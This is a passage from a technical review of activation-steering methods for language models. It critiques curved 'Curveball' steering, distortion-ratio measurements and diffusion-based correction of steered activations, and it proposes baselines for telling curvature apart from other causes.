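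Raval and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, they measured the largest increase in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched the behaviour. For four tones of writing, another language model scored the responses from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
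| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Accepting correction | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The results are more mixed than the researchers' claim that Curveball steering consistently outperforms linear steering. In Llama, linear steering did better on four of the eight traits, and its rudeness score was more than three times as high. In Phi, Curveball steering did better on all the multiple-choice tests, but linear steering had almost no effect on them, even though it changed the tone of Phi's writing by 61 to 90 points. This suggests that something other than geometry, such as the range of steering strengths, may have limited linear steering on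 those tests.

These scores measure how strongly a model expresses a trait, but not its fluency or general ability, so they can't show whether curved steering damages the output less than straight steering.

### Curvature and scale in the distortion ratio

The case for curvature in this study rests on a distortion ratio. Raval and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress each activation into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and reconstruct it with a decoder. If J is the decoder's Jacobian, a small step δ in the code moves the reconstructed activation by a distance of about

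√( δᵀJᵀJδ )

They found the shortest path between two codes, measured in this way, and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the codes. (Their full measure also makes paths longer where the decoders are uncertain.) The ratio was often well above 1 and varied between concepts, which they interpret as evidence against a linear geometry.

But, as in the persona study, the two distances have different units. Suppose the decoder maps codes onto a flat plane and only multiplies them by 5. Every path becomes five times as long after decoding, so the ratio is 5 even though there is no curvature. If the decoder stretches one direction by 5 and leaves another unchanged, the ratio varies from 1 to 5 depending on the direction between the two codes. Such rescaling is likely because training encourages codes with a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the scale of the activations.

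Dividing the same path length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would remove this problem. That ratio would be 1 in both flat examples and greater than 1 on a curve. The current distortion ratio doesn't separate curvature from scale, so differences between concepts may reflect how widely their activations are spread.

A simulation with spheres of known curvature has a related problem, because the steering steps get larger relative to the sphere's radius as curvature increases. The researchers set the radius to 10/κ, varied κ from 0.1 to 20, and used steering strengths up to 20. Curveball steering stayed closer to the sphere as κ increased, and in the most curved cases it deviated a third as much as linear steering. But the radius shrinks from 100 to 0.5 over this range, so a linear step of length 20 is a fifth of the radius on the largest sphere and 40 times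 the radius on the smallest.

The approximate inverse in this simulation also outputs a weighted average of the original points, so it can't move an activation far outside them, however large α becomes. This limit could explain part of the method's advantage at high strengths. A fair test would keep the step at a fixed fraction of the radius and add a linear method with the same limit.

### Returning steered activations to their usual range

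Another approach lets a linear edit push the activation wherever it goes, then corrects the result. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* describes a diffusion model trained on a billion activations from ordinary web text. Image generators often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples. In training, the researchers mixed each activation z with random noise ε,

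z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

and taught a network to predict the direction that leads back from the mixture to the activation. Starting from pure noise (t = 1), the network can generate new activations. Starting from a partly noisy activation, it replaces what the noise has hidden with something more typical.

To correct a steered activation, they mixed it with noise in equal parts (t = 0.5) and then removed the noise in 20 steps. They hoped this would remove unusual features and preserve the intended concept. They applied the correction to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model steered with 500 dictionary vectors from a sparse autoencoder. A language model scored each output on how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Stronger steering normally raises the concept score but lowers the fluency score, and the correction improved this tradeoff. In one example about scientific testing,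 steering alone repeated a single phrase, while steering with the correction produced a readable sentence.

The correction also helped when steering the model towards three personas. For an "evil" persona, the corrected method at a strength of 3 received the same fluency score as the uncorrected method at a strength of 2. That score was only 34 out of 100, so the correction reduced the damage to fluency but didn't prevent it. The researchers compared the methods across a range of strengths, so the benefit doesn't come simply from weaker steering.

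These results are good evidence that some of the damage comes from unusual activations. They don't show that natural activations lie on a curve. Suppose that activations along some direction follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, in units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A perfect denoiser would then multiply a steered value by an average of

s / √(s² + 1)

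The correction reduces a steered value of 10 to about 7.1 if s = 1 and to about 1 if s = 0.1. It removes most of a push in directions where natural activations hardly vary and leaves much of it where they vary widely. The points in this example form a flat cloud, and a linear formula would be enough to make the correction.

The tests of the diffusion model don't rule out this possibility. The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of real and generated activations, so a flat cloud with the right mean and covariance would get a perfect score. Another test replaced real activations with denoised ones, which increased the language model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, but the test didn't include a linear denoiser.

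Finer structure may matter. The researchers trained diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for a smaller Llama model and found that steering towards positive sentiment kept improving as the diffusion models got better. Even a small network should learn means and covariances easily, so the later gains probably come from something more complicated, possibly curvature or separate clusters of activations.

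### Telling curvature apart from other causes

At least three things besides curvature could explain degraded output. The steering vector may overlap with other concepts, it may be too long, or the right direction may differ between inputs. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it over curvature |
|---|---|
| Overlapping concepts | The side effect grows in proportion to the strength and reverses when steering reverses |
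| Excessive strength | Edits of the same length do similar damage wherever they end |
| Directions that vary by input | A separate straight vector for each group of inputs works as well as a curve |

The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis proposes that overlap between concepts causes steering failures. In its simplest form, overlap doesn't require curvature. Suppose a steering vector for joy has length 5 and a cosine of 0.2 with a direction for informality. Adding the vector also adds 1 unit of informality, adding half of it adds 0.5, and subtracting it removes 1. Removing the shared component from the steering vector would prevent these changes in informality. On a circle, by contrast, a step along the tangent in either direction ends outside the circle, so reversing the step doesn't change the sign of the error.

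The number experiment separates these explanations fairly well. The output had the intended spread at means of 300 and 700, but straight steering made it too wide in between. A fixed overlap between the vector for the mean and a direction for the spread would have changed the spread steadily all the way to 700, so it can't explain why the extra width disappears there. In the weekday experiment, the straight path similarly gives a natural answer at both ends but skips the answers between them.

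Excessive steering strength is also an unlikely explanation in these experiments, because neither path goes beyond a natural endpoint. Halfway from Monday to Thursday on an ideal weekday circle of radius 1, the straight path has moved the activation by 0.97 and the curved path has moved it by 1.25. The curved path gives the more natural output despite the larger edit, so where the edit ends matters more here than its size.

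Open-ended steering is different because it often uses vectors so long that normalisation alone could explain the damage. The validity-decay model attributes the damage to distance from a manifold, but its tests never measure that distance. The diffusion experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause, since moving activations back improved fluency. Comparing the diffusion model with a linear correction based on the same mean and covariance would show whether the improvement depends on any structure beyond those two statistics.

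The third rival explanation is the hardest to separate from curvature, because the right direction also varies with position on a curve. Raval and colleagues cite earlier findings that the same steering vector can work well on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. In their data on accepting correction, they clustered the activations without the trait and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed considerably from the overall one. Raval and colleagues suggest that linear steering uses a compromise between the groups' directions, while Curveball steering adapts to each group.

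That explanation fits several flat clusters equally well. The measurement can also exaggerate the differences between the steering vectors. Suppose the responses without the trait average −4 in one cluster and +4 in another along a direction unrelated to the trait. If half of this variation is specific to those responses, the matching responses with the trait will average −2 and +2. The first cluster's steering vector then includes +2 along the unrelated direction, and the second includes −2, even though the trait has the same direction everywhere. Sorting by the subject of the prompt instead would avoid this.

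Curveball steering also varies the length of its edits. In Llama, it beat linear steering on three behaviours, and for these, activations farther from their counterparts with the trait tended to receive larger edits (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). For accepting correction, where it did worse, the correlation was −0.42. For the four tones of writing, the correlations were between about 0 and 0.14. The successes may therefore depend on choosing a suitable edit strength for each input, which a linear method could also do.

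Two more baselines would help settle this. One would use a separate linear vector for each cluster, and the other would use a single direction but adjust its strength for each input. If Curveball steering did better than both at the same level of fluency, the case for curvature in open-ended behaviour would be much stronger. The persona experiment needs similar baselines.
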